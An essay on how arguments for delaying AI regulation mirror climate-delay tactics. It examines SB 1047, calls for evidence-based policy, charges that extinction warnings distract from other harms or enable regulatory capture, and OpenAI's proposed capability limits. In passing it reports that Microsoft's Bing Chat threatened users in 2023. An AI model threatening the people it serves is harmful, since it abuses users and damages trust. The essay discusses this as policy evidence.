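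Anthropic makes an argument like fossil fuel solutionism in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave it to others. Anthropic also makes this argument about countries, writing that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" because the countries that lead can shape the rules.

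The fit is partial because some safety research requires the most advanced models, whereas climate research doesn't require selling oil. Still, each careful company that joins the frontier adds a competitor to the race, and every company can believe that it is the careful one. The argument becomes delay if a company cites its good intentions to resist rules. Anthropic's record is mixed. In August 2024 it wrote that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain, and the AI Now Institute treats this as foot-dragging. One hedged letter is weak evidence of delay, because a company can have honest doubts about a bill.

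Pledges and summits are the AI version of "all talk, little action". Lamb and colleagues give the example of a British government that answered a question about climate policy by praising its "world-leading record". On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI and was instead building "world-leading capability" to test it. The institute Sunak set up does test models, and a government that understands them can write better laws. But according to Casper and colleagues, Britain was still relying on a non-statutory approach in February 2025.

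Company pledges can have the same problem. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that none of the company heads who endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 named a model whose release they would delay. But none of them claimed that the endorsement made laws unnecessary, which would have made it a delay argument.

SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, offered a carrot without a stick. It would have given AI developers a legal defence against some lawsuits if they got their models certified as safe. The AI Now Institute describes this as letting companies certify themselves, although the bill gave the job to private organizations approved by the state. Rewards can work well, since companies know their own models better than any regulator and have less reason to hide problems from someone helping them. However, the companies that most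 need supervision are the most likely to turn down a voluntary scheme. That may be tolerable for ordinary products, but if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a scheme that covers every developer but one may achieve very little.

### Who pays, and what slowing AI would cost

On 15 August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that they were "very concerned" about SB 1047's effect on the state's "innovation economy". a16z argues that groups calling for oversight often help "entrench the incumbents already in power".

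Regulation can burden start-ups more than large companies. An audit that costs $1 million takes a tenth of the budget of a company that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. Lawmakers can solve much of this problem by exempting small companies, as New York's RAISE Act does. Anyone who says that the RAISE Act crushes start-ups therefore has to explain how it does so despite the exemption.

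Open models, which anyone can download, are harder to exempt. A developer can't switch off a model running on thousands of other people's computers, so a rule requiring a working off switch could amount to a ban. That would hurt academics and poorer countries, which rely on cheap models they can run and adapt themselves. In *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), investors at a16z complain that policymakers wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk. The complaint is fair for most open models but much weaker for one that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

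Anyone who makes this appeal should, by Lamb and colleagues' test, also mention that a catastrophe would hit poorer countries too, and that those countries have even less influence over the companies that might cause one. The AI argument only partly matches the climate one because it is usually about harm to businesses, and paperwork for a start-up is a different kind of burden from a family being unable to afford heating.

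#### Slowing AI costs lives

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, made the most extreme version of the argument that slowing AI would do harm in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths a form of murder. His claim resembles the oil-industry official's warning of starvation.

But Andreessen's argument is harder to dismiss than the oil official's. Replacing a coal plant with wind turbines costs money, but people still get the same electricity, along with cleaner air. Slowing AI postpones its benefits, and there may be no substitute for some of them, such as a cancer drug that only AI would have found. Arguments about the downsides of acting therefore deserve more weight against slowing AI than against cutting emissions.

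How much more depends on the numbers. Suppose that AI would prevent 2 million deaths a year, about 3% of all deaths, and that slowing it for a year would postpone this by a year. The slowdown then costs 2 million lives. Suppose also that it reduces the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a tenth. With 8.2 billion people alive, the two groups' estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's study give these results:

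- Sceptics: a tenth of 0.12% is 0.012%, which saves about 1 million lives on average.
- Worried group: a tenth of 20% is 2%, which saves about 164 million.

The sceptics should oppose this slowdown and the worried group should support it, even though they agree completely about the benefits of AI. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much larger losses to avoid extinction. But if a slowdown didn't reduce the risk, for instance because China took the lead and was less careful, 2 million lives would be lost for nothing.

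The benefits are forecasts too, so Andreessen can't demand strong evidence of danger without demanding it for the claim that AI will save lives. A slowdown also needn't apply to all AI, since a limit on the largest general-purpose models could exempt specialized medical models.

Most proposed measures would not delay cures by a year. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time, and an audit takes money and perhaps weeks. Licensing could hold up a release for months and keep some companies out of the market. Only a slowdown or a moratorium would postpone a large share of AI's benefits. The appeal to well-being becomes an argument for delay when a speaker uses the benefits lost to a moratorium to argue against incident reporting.

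### Waiting for evidence

The demand for more evidence doesn't quite match anything on the list. Policy perfectionism is the nearest match, but people who want to wait for evidence about AI more often fear passing the wrong law than losing public support. Their argument is closer to the tobacco industry's argument that "more research is needed".

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 24 September 2024) is the best-known statement of the view. The 17 academics wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. Five days later, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying California needed practices "rooted in science and fact".

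The investor Martin Casado of a16z took a harder line that December in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024), arguing that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". Gaining that understanding could take a very long time.

#### The case against a high standard

Casper and colleagues, who are computer scientists, think that demanding too much evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and can choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some dangers also give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Much of the research on AI also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics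 they have funded.

Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, such as which models they may release. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them document risks. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

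Their 15 proposals are all process rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessment, document how they would shut a model down, and report serious incidents. None of these rules requires people to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they argue from history. They print three calls for caution and invite readers to guess which came from the tobacco and climate disputes and which from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. The three sound alike, but calls to wait were wrong about tobacco because the evidence of harm was already strong. Similar wording can't show that the evidence of danger from AI is as strong. Governments have also acted too early. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and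 some of them developed a rare nerve disorder.

The paper also objects that five of the 17 academics had industry ties that their statement did not disclose. The academics should have disclosed these ties, but the omission does not weaken their argument. Casado was more open, telling an audience in December 2024, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", according to Fortune (2024).

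#### What defenders can answer

Bommasani and colleagues could reply that they never opposed process rules. In their statement, they say that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, that a registry of capable models might improve transparency, and that there should be a way to report harm after release. They also warn that much riskier models are likely to emerge soon. Casper and colleagues rightly complain that the statement gives regulators no particular job in any of this. But its high standard applied only to "highly committal" policy, while Casado's version has no such limit.

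Defenders can also say that process rules are more burdensome than Casper and colleagues admit. They call the risk of some unintended paperwork "practically negligible", but one of their own proposals would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could make lawsuits much more expensive to lose. The usual way of deciding which models to cover, by the computing power used to train them, is also crude. Casper and colleagues answer that a crude threshold is good enough for registration, since a mistake only leads to unnecessary paperwork. This answer works less well for outside audits, where a mistake would impose more than a form.

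Narayanan and Kapoor offer a deeper defence in their book *AI Snake Oil*, where they write that estimating the probability of catastrophe is "not meaningful" because we have no past data. If so, nobody can show that the probability is high enough to justify strict rules or low enough to ignore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting on limited evidence can lead to ineffective or harmful policies, and waiting can leave society unprotected.

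California's experience suggests that asking for evidence can lead to rules that collect it. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and five of the 17 academics helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which includes safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. All three appear in some form among Casper and colleagues' 15 proposals. California could have had these rules a year earlier, but only by accepting the rest of SB 1047.

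The newsletter Transformer noted in 2024 that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy also doubted that AI could be catastrophic. A coder can separate the two positions by asking what evidence the speaker would consider enough and whether the speaker supports a rule that would collect it. Bommasani and colleagues supported such rules and tried to answer the first question by proposing a blueprint for deciding in advance which policy should follow from which discovery. Someone who can't name any sufficient evidence and opposes collecting more is making a delay argument.

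### "Nobody can stop it" and "it is too late"

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. Eight months later he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The danger may have grown, or the politics may have changed, but anyone who had relied on the first essay to rule out a slowdown would have given up too early.

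Amodei's reasons were good, and they still make a permanent halt look very difficult. But governments have held back other technologies. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have done it. There was never much money in cloning, though, and AI is worth trillions of dollars, so AI is harder to hold back.

The argument that AI can't be stopped often goes unstated. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by American state committees on AI, found that they frequently presented the technology as unavoidable and rarely considered slowing or refusing it. Coders looking for explicit claims would miss this assumption. It becomes delay when people conclude from "we can't stop AI" that "there is no point in regulating it". That doesn't follow, because regulation can reduce the harm from something we can't stop, as seat belts do for traffic accidents.

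Doomism, the category in Lamb and colleagues' scheme for despair that is supposed to lead people to give up on prevention, fits the AI debate badly. The best-known AI pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for decades. On 1 April 2022, in a post that was only partly a joke, he wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem". But he told his readers to keep improving the odds, however small, and a year later he called in Time magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs.

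Despair about AI is also a different kind of mistake from despair about climate change. Every tenth of a degree of warming does some damage, so it is never too late to prevent some of it. Human extinction is all or nothing, so giving up on prevention would make sense if extinction were certain, but nobody knows that it is. A coder should therefore judge a statement by what the speaker wants people to do, not by how gloomy the forecast sounds. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and demands a treaty is not arguing for delay.

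## When warnings about AI are themselves called delay

Tobacco and oil companies stalled regulation by playing danger down. Some critics think AI companies stall it by playing danger up. The complaint goes back at least to 2023, when the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines. Critics make three charges, often together:

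- Distraction: talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI causes today, and so postpones rules on them.
- Marketing: a product that might end humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth buying or investing in.
- Capture: rules meant to prevent extinction would leave AI to a few big companies and shut out their competitors.

The charges need different evidence. For instance, a company that wants to capture regulation needs a law to pass, while one that wants a distraction may be happy with no law.

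### The case for each charge

AlgorithmWatch bases its charge of distraction on the order of events in 2023. In March, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped developing them. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked, rather than plotting this in secret.

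This sequence is consistent with the charge but doesn't prove it, because executives who sincerely wanted a moratorium would also have carried on if their competitors did. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, with many rules on present harms such as discrimination in hiring. When it later postponed some of them, the Commission mainly argued that technical standards were not ready, which has nothing to do with extinction. AlgorithmWatch also cites as a precedent the hyperloop, a proposed system of capsules in tubes, which it says Musk promoted in 2013 to stop California's high-speed railway. California began building the railway two years later.

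*The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) describes seven moves that technology companies use to avoid being governed. One is to talk about extinction, which diverts journalists and politicians from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. Mulgan, a former adviser to Tony Blair, also says AI companies have a motive to use such warnings as marketing, because they have to tell investors that their technology will transform the world.

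But companies can advertise AI's power without mentioning extinction. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Fear can also cost a company money. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would not go public that year "given everything happening with safety". Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect instead that OpenAI and Anthropic may have wanted a slowdown for the sake of their finances, because they were spending money so fast.

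Wimbish and Dayen mainly accuse the big AI companies of trying to control their own regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested that the biggest companies should be allowed to coordinate, and there were signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up an organization to write their own standards. Wimbish and Dayen call this "cartelization" and would rather the government used existing laws.

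People who agree on little else share this suspicion. The New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues for regulation but against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports that critics think the safety push is designed to sideline American companies that favour open models.

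The best precedent, from conservative commentator Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major ("trunk") airline in 40 years. That record is a good argument against letting an agency decide who may build AI, but a poor one against disclosure rules like New York's, which exempt small companies.

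### What Alexander's reply answers

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". He points to surveys in which academics with no company ties are also worried, and to people who gave up money to warn the public. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

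He also shows that some company leaders voiced the fear long before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about the dangers of superintelligence. He did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate instead of racing.

This evidence is about where the warnings came from, and much of the dispute is about how companies use them:

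| Charge | What Alexander's evidence answers | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Companies did not invent the danger to avoid rules on present harms. | Sincere warnings may still take time away from those harms. |
| Marketing | Amodei was worried before he had anything to sell. | The warnings may still impress investors now. |
| Capture | Amodei wanted developers to cooperate before he ran one. | Sincere people may still write rules that favour their own companies. |

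Economists call the problem in the last row "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the same bans. A company head can have both motives for supporting a regulation.

The point about early warnings also holds better for some leaders than for others. In 2017, Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired, proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Brockman may have changed his mind since, but his record is no evidence that his later warnings are independent of business interests.

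Alexander's remaining argument is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is persuasive against the charge that the warnings are a distraction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that one House Democrat wanted to "act with urgency" after Anthropic insiders warned of extinction, and a company trying to avoid regulation would hardly want that. The argument doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture, because that charge assumes the company wants regulation.

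Critics can also accept that the warnings are sincere and still reject them. Karpf (2026) writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the people issuing them "do believe what they are saying", but that nobody else has to believe it.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the distraction charge on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT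 had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be chance. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, their concern about present harms should have fallen. Participants in every group also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

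One result in the second study went the other way. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third study repeated the test and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, which would be a small effect even if it were real.

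The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Asking people to rate a harm also reminds them of it, whereas the critics fear that people won't think of it at all. Nor do the ratings measure how institutions divide limited time, since a person can rate two dangers as very serious even when a committee has time for a hearing on only one.

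### Does it distract funders and legislators?

Concern about extinction from AI surged in the spring of 2023, so that year offers a rough test of how such concern affects funding and policy. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks.

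In Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023, after an adjustment for general interest in AI, more searching for existential risk went with somewhat more searching for the Algorithmic Justice League and somewhat less for copyright. There was no clear effect for most related topics. Copyright is one of the subjects that Mulgan says extinction talk crowds out, but it still gets attention. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train AI. Butterick, a lawyer in eight of them, objects to extinction scenarios for a different reason, saying that they spread fear without pointing to realistic changes in policy.

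Some evidence supports the critics. Three of the four round tables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if they do handle them.

All of this evidence is hard to interpret because every kind of interest in AI was growing. Present harms might have received even more money and attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

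Public-opinion data can't show what happens to legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Voters may worry about deepfakes as much as ever while a committee spends its year on superintelligence. To find out, researchers would have to count hearings, staff hours and bills before and after a wave of warnings, and check whether the time came from work on present harms or from something unrelated, such as farm policy. Congress's reaction in September 2026 shows that warnings can get legislators' attention, but not what that attention displaced. Congress has passed at least one law on a present harm, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

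The two causes also compete more over some policies than others. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) find that people focused on present harms and people focused on losing control of AI support many of the same proposals. Both groups blame competitive pressure and weak accountability. An audit requirement could serve both, while a treaty on superintelligence would do little for someone rejected by a biased hiring system.

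### Why a company would publicise the danger

Oil companies did not publicly warn that their product might end civilization. AlgorithmWatch points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the likelihood or scale of a catastrophe.

One likely reason for the difference is that AI's danger and value come from the same ability. Warming the planet doesn't make petrol more useful, but a model that could design a dangerous virus may also be good at designing medicines. Admitting the danger therefore harms an AI company's sales less, and may even help them. The timing also differs, because every litre of petrol sold adds to warming, while a warning about superintelligence is mostly about products the company has not sold yet. A simpler explanation is that some people founded AI companies because they were already afraid of AI.

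A coder can't treat a company's warning about AI as proof of either good faith or a trick. The warning becomes a delay argument when the speaker uses it to justify doing less, for example by saying that rules on deepfakes must wait because extinction matters more, or that only the companies understand AI well enough to regulate it.

#### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer

A proposal by Altman and Brockman can serve as a test. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

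OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5. Researchers usually use the logarithm of this number, called loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5.

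Publishing perplexity figures would be an odd marketing choice, because few customers care about perplexity and competitors care a lot. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. A limit on all companies would let slower ones catch up while the leaders waited, which a leader trying to shut out competitors should not want. But it would also spare the leaders the expense of the next huge training run, and a company with a large safety department could meet the conditions for going past the limit sooner than a start-up could. Whether the limit favors the leaders depends largely on who sets those conditions and who decides whether a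 company has met them.

The proposal distracts from rules on present harms only if someone cites it as a reason not to pass them. Mulgan complains that companies nearly always offer work on model safety as an alternative to legislation. The proposal would be an example of this if OpenAI cited its limits in opposing a bill.

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company could stop the first stage just short of the limit, spend ten times as much on the second, and produce a model far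 better at programming or AI research without exceeding the limit.

No measure is perfect, so an objection like Kaplan's could be a way of stalling. But his is specific, other researchers can check it, and it came with data that Anthropic had not published before. It is strongest against a limit based on loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed using other measurements as well.

Outsiders still have trouble checking what the companies say. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence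 METR found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, but the public would need some of the same information to check whether a company was keeping to a limit.

By early December the companies had not agreed on any limit. The proposal will be much better evidence of good faith once a limit keeps a company from building a stronger model that it could otherwise build.

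### Delay by people who want action

The distraction charge can itself delay action if it becomes whataboutism, a demand that governments deal with today's harms first. People can make this demand in good faith. Stern describes three ways sincere supporters of climate action can delay it, and each has a parallel in AI.

One form of delay is to insist on transforming the whole system and refuse smaller steps. The AI version is to reject incident reporting because only a worldwide halt would be enough. Stern argues that small cuts in emissions are easier to achieve, and that early cuts are worth more because greenhouse gases stay in the air for so long. AI risk has no equivalent buildup of gas, but early incident reports do accumulate as evidence for later regulators. However, small steps can use up the political will for large ones. Stern says that whether this happens is a question for research,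 and cites solar panels as a gradual change that began to transform an energy system. American state laws are a mildly encouraging example for AI, since California's disclosure law did not stop Illinois from adding independent audits a year later.

Lamb and colleagues sometimes dismiss targets as empty talk. Stern replies that even a verbal target can help if campaigners, investors and competitors hold people to it. Something like this happened with the perplexity figures. After OpenAI published them, Kokotajlo said it had shared more than Anthropic, and within days Anthropic published its own. If critics treated every such announcement as a trick, companies would have less reason to make more of them.

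The third is to concentrate on adapting to climate change, which can make people feel safer while emissions continue. For AI, adaptation includes securing software against AI hackers and watching for engineered diseases. These measures are worth having against misuse, but they would probably do much less against an AI that nobody could control, and adaptation would be impossible if such an AI caused human extinction.

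People who fear that AI could get out of control also disagree about what counts as acting. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses whether employees who think their company is being reckless should quit and warn the world. Scott Alexander opposes making that the rule. According to Buterin, Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C" in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to an ordinary race for dominance. If the lead turned out to be only a few weeks, plan C would have put off much of the safety work until there was no time left to do it.

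## Judging whether a speaker is using an argument to delay

When an energy minister says technology will solve climate change, the minister may be describing a real policy if the country is replacing its coal plants, but may want an excuse to keep drilling if the country lives off oil exports. Pflieger and De Pryck made a similar comparison in 2023 when they criticized Lamb and colleagues' list of twelve delay arguments. They objected that the list classified arguments by their words and ignored who was speaking, to whom, and why, so people could use it to dismiss almost any criticism of climate policy. For example, an oil company that wants no carbon tax and a charity that wants a fairer one could both warn that the tax would hurt poor families.

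Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, agree that the speaker matters and offer six questions for judging intent, by which they mean whether someone is purposefully spreading misinformation. They distinguish intent from motive, which is private, and judge intent from what outsiders can observe, such as what people do and whom they work with. Because certainty is rare, they recommend answers like "highly likely", "more likely" or "unlikely".

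### The six questions

Lamb and Mattila reviewed all the articles on Google Scholar up to March 2024 that cited either the twelve delay arguments or CARDS. They selected those that analysed the language of climate policy, then examined how each one judged whether a speaker meant to mislead. Few discussed intent openly, and many only implied it by choosing to study oil companies or right-wing think tanks. Three kinds of evidence recurred: the speaker's interests, behaviour and track record.

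Lamb and Mattila suggested the other three questions themselves, about density, ambiguity and professional setting, and they call for empirical work on all three. They found no study of density, though two articles had linked inconsistent policies, a form of ambiguity, to obstruction.

| Question | What could point to stalling | Why an honest speaker might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Interests: would action cost the speaker money? | An oil company opposes a carbon tax. | People often work in industries they believe in. |
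| Behaviour: do the speaker's actions contradict the words? | A company advertises clean energy but hardly invests in it. | Plans change, and big organizations are inconsistent. |
| Track record: has the speaker spread misleading claims before? | Someone who used to deny warming now says that action costs too much. | People change their minds. |
| Density: does the speaker make many delay claims at once? | A debater raises ten weak objections faster than anyone can answer them. | A bill can have ten faults. |
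| Ambiguity: is it unclear whether the speaker wants action? | A politician attacks every policy and never proposes one. | Some people don't know what to do. |
| Professional setting: is the speaker a trained communicator? | The claim appears in an expensive advertisement. | Honest campaigners buy advertisements too. |

The first three questions are better established only because other researchers already use them. The review did not test whether any of the six identifies people who were misleading the public. Researchers could test this on speakers whose private papers later became public, by checking which questions would have identified the deceivers.

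Two of the questions need rewording for AI. Lamb and Mattila ask whether a text leaves doubt about the need for ambitious climate action. Someone who honestly thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely will always leave such doubt, so it is fairer to ask whether the speaker says which measures they would accept and what evidence would change their mind. The question about track record has a similar problem, since a sincere sceptic will have repeated the same doubts for years. A better question is whether the objections change when the facts change or when legislators rewrite the bill.

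Checking the claim also comes before judging the speaker's intent. Lamb and Mattila acknowledge that their approach assumes somebody is spreading misinformation and can only help judge whether it is deliberate. They call such judgements subjective and imprecise, and warn against using the "delay" label to stifle arguments about who should bear the costs of climate policy. Those arguments reflect real concerns, and having them can strengthen public support.

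### What a contradiction adds

The strongest evidence would be a written plan to mislead, like the tobacco executive's "Doubt is our product" memo. The next strongest is a difference between what a speaker says in private and in public. Lamb and Mattila's example is ExxonMobil, which discussed the causes and risks of climate change internally but played them down to outsiders, as Supran and Oreskes documented in 2017. That difference makes it unlikely that the company was simply ignorant. Its top managers had heard the internal view, because James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed them on the greenhouse effect in 1977. A defender of the company therefore can't easily explain the difference by saying that scientists wrote the internal papers and another department wrote the advertisements.

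A calculation with invented numbers shows how much stronger a contradiction can be than a financial interest as evidence of stalling. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a speaker is stalling, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that 90% of people who stall have a financial interest in the outcome, as do 60% of sincere speakers, because many people who know about AI work in the industry.

- Financial interest: it is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as common among stallers, so the odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27%.
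- Contradiction between private and public statements: if it is eight times as likely among stallers, the odds become 12 to 4, or 75%.

With the same numbers, learning that a speaker has no financial interest would be more informative than learning that they have one. Only 10% of stallers lack an interest, compared with 40% of sincere speakers, so the odds that the speaker is stalling would fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

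The result also depends on how suspicious someone was to begin with. Someone who began with a 5% suspicion would reach only 39% after learning of both the interest and the contradiction, while someone who began at 50% would reach 92%. People who already distrust the AI industry will therefore end up much more suspicious after seeing the same evidence.

Lamb and Mattila suggest counting how many of the six questions get a yes, since one yes may leave room for doubt but many should not. This works only if the answers are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each yes is 1.5 times as likely from a staller as from anyone else. Six independent yeses would raise a 20% probability that the speaker is stalling to 74%, almost as high as the contradiction did. But a paid lobbyist will usually have an interest, speak professionally and make many arguments at once, all because they are a lobbyist. If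 the six answers amounted to only two independent pieces of evidence, the probability would rise to just 36%.

### Where AI companies exert influence

To compare a speaker's words with their actions, a reader needs to know where to look for the actions. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024 about how AI companies influence policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers talk about, for example by telling them that regulation would make America lose the race with China. Ordinary lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9.

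The interviewers had shown the experts a list of methods to choose from, so the counts partly reflect that list. The sample was also small, and none of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Still, most of them did not share the common suspicion that companies had captured American AI policy, and those who worried about it mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of those three thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars.

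Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Such an AI company admits the danger but hides its opposition to regulation, whereas ExxonMobil hid what it knew about the danger. The company's public statements won't reveal this gap, so researchers need lobbying records, leaked drafts or the testimony of legislators' staff.

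### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, get yearly outside audits, and have a way to shut their models down. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). By July, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, was publicly accusing the investment firm a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements".

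In a letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) told Wiener that it had investments in nearly 100 AI firms. It offered this as a reason to trust its judgement, but the investments also give it a large financial interest, which it openly declared. The letter lists seven faults in the bill, then adds that the bill is unconstitutional, reaches beyond California's borders and duplicates existing law. That is a high density of objections, but a company's lawyers normally raise every objection they can find, so the density adds little to what we already knew about the firm's interests.

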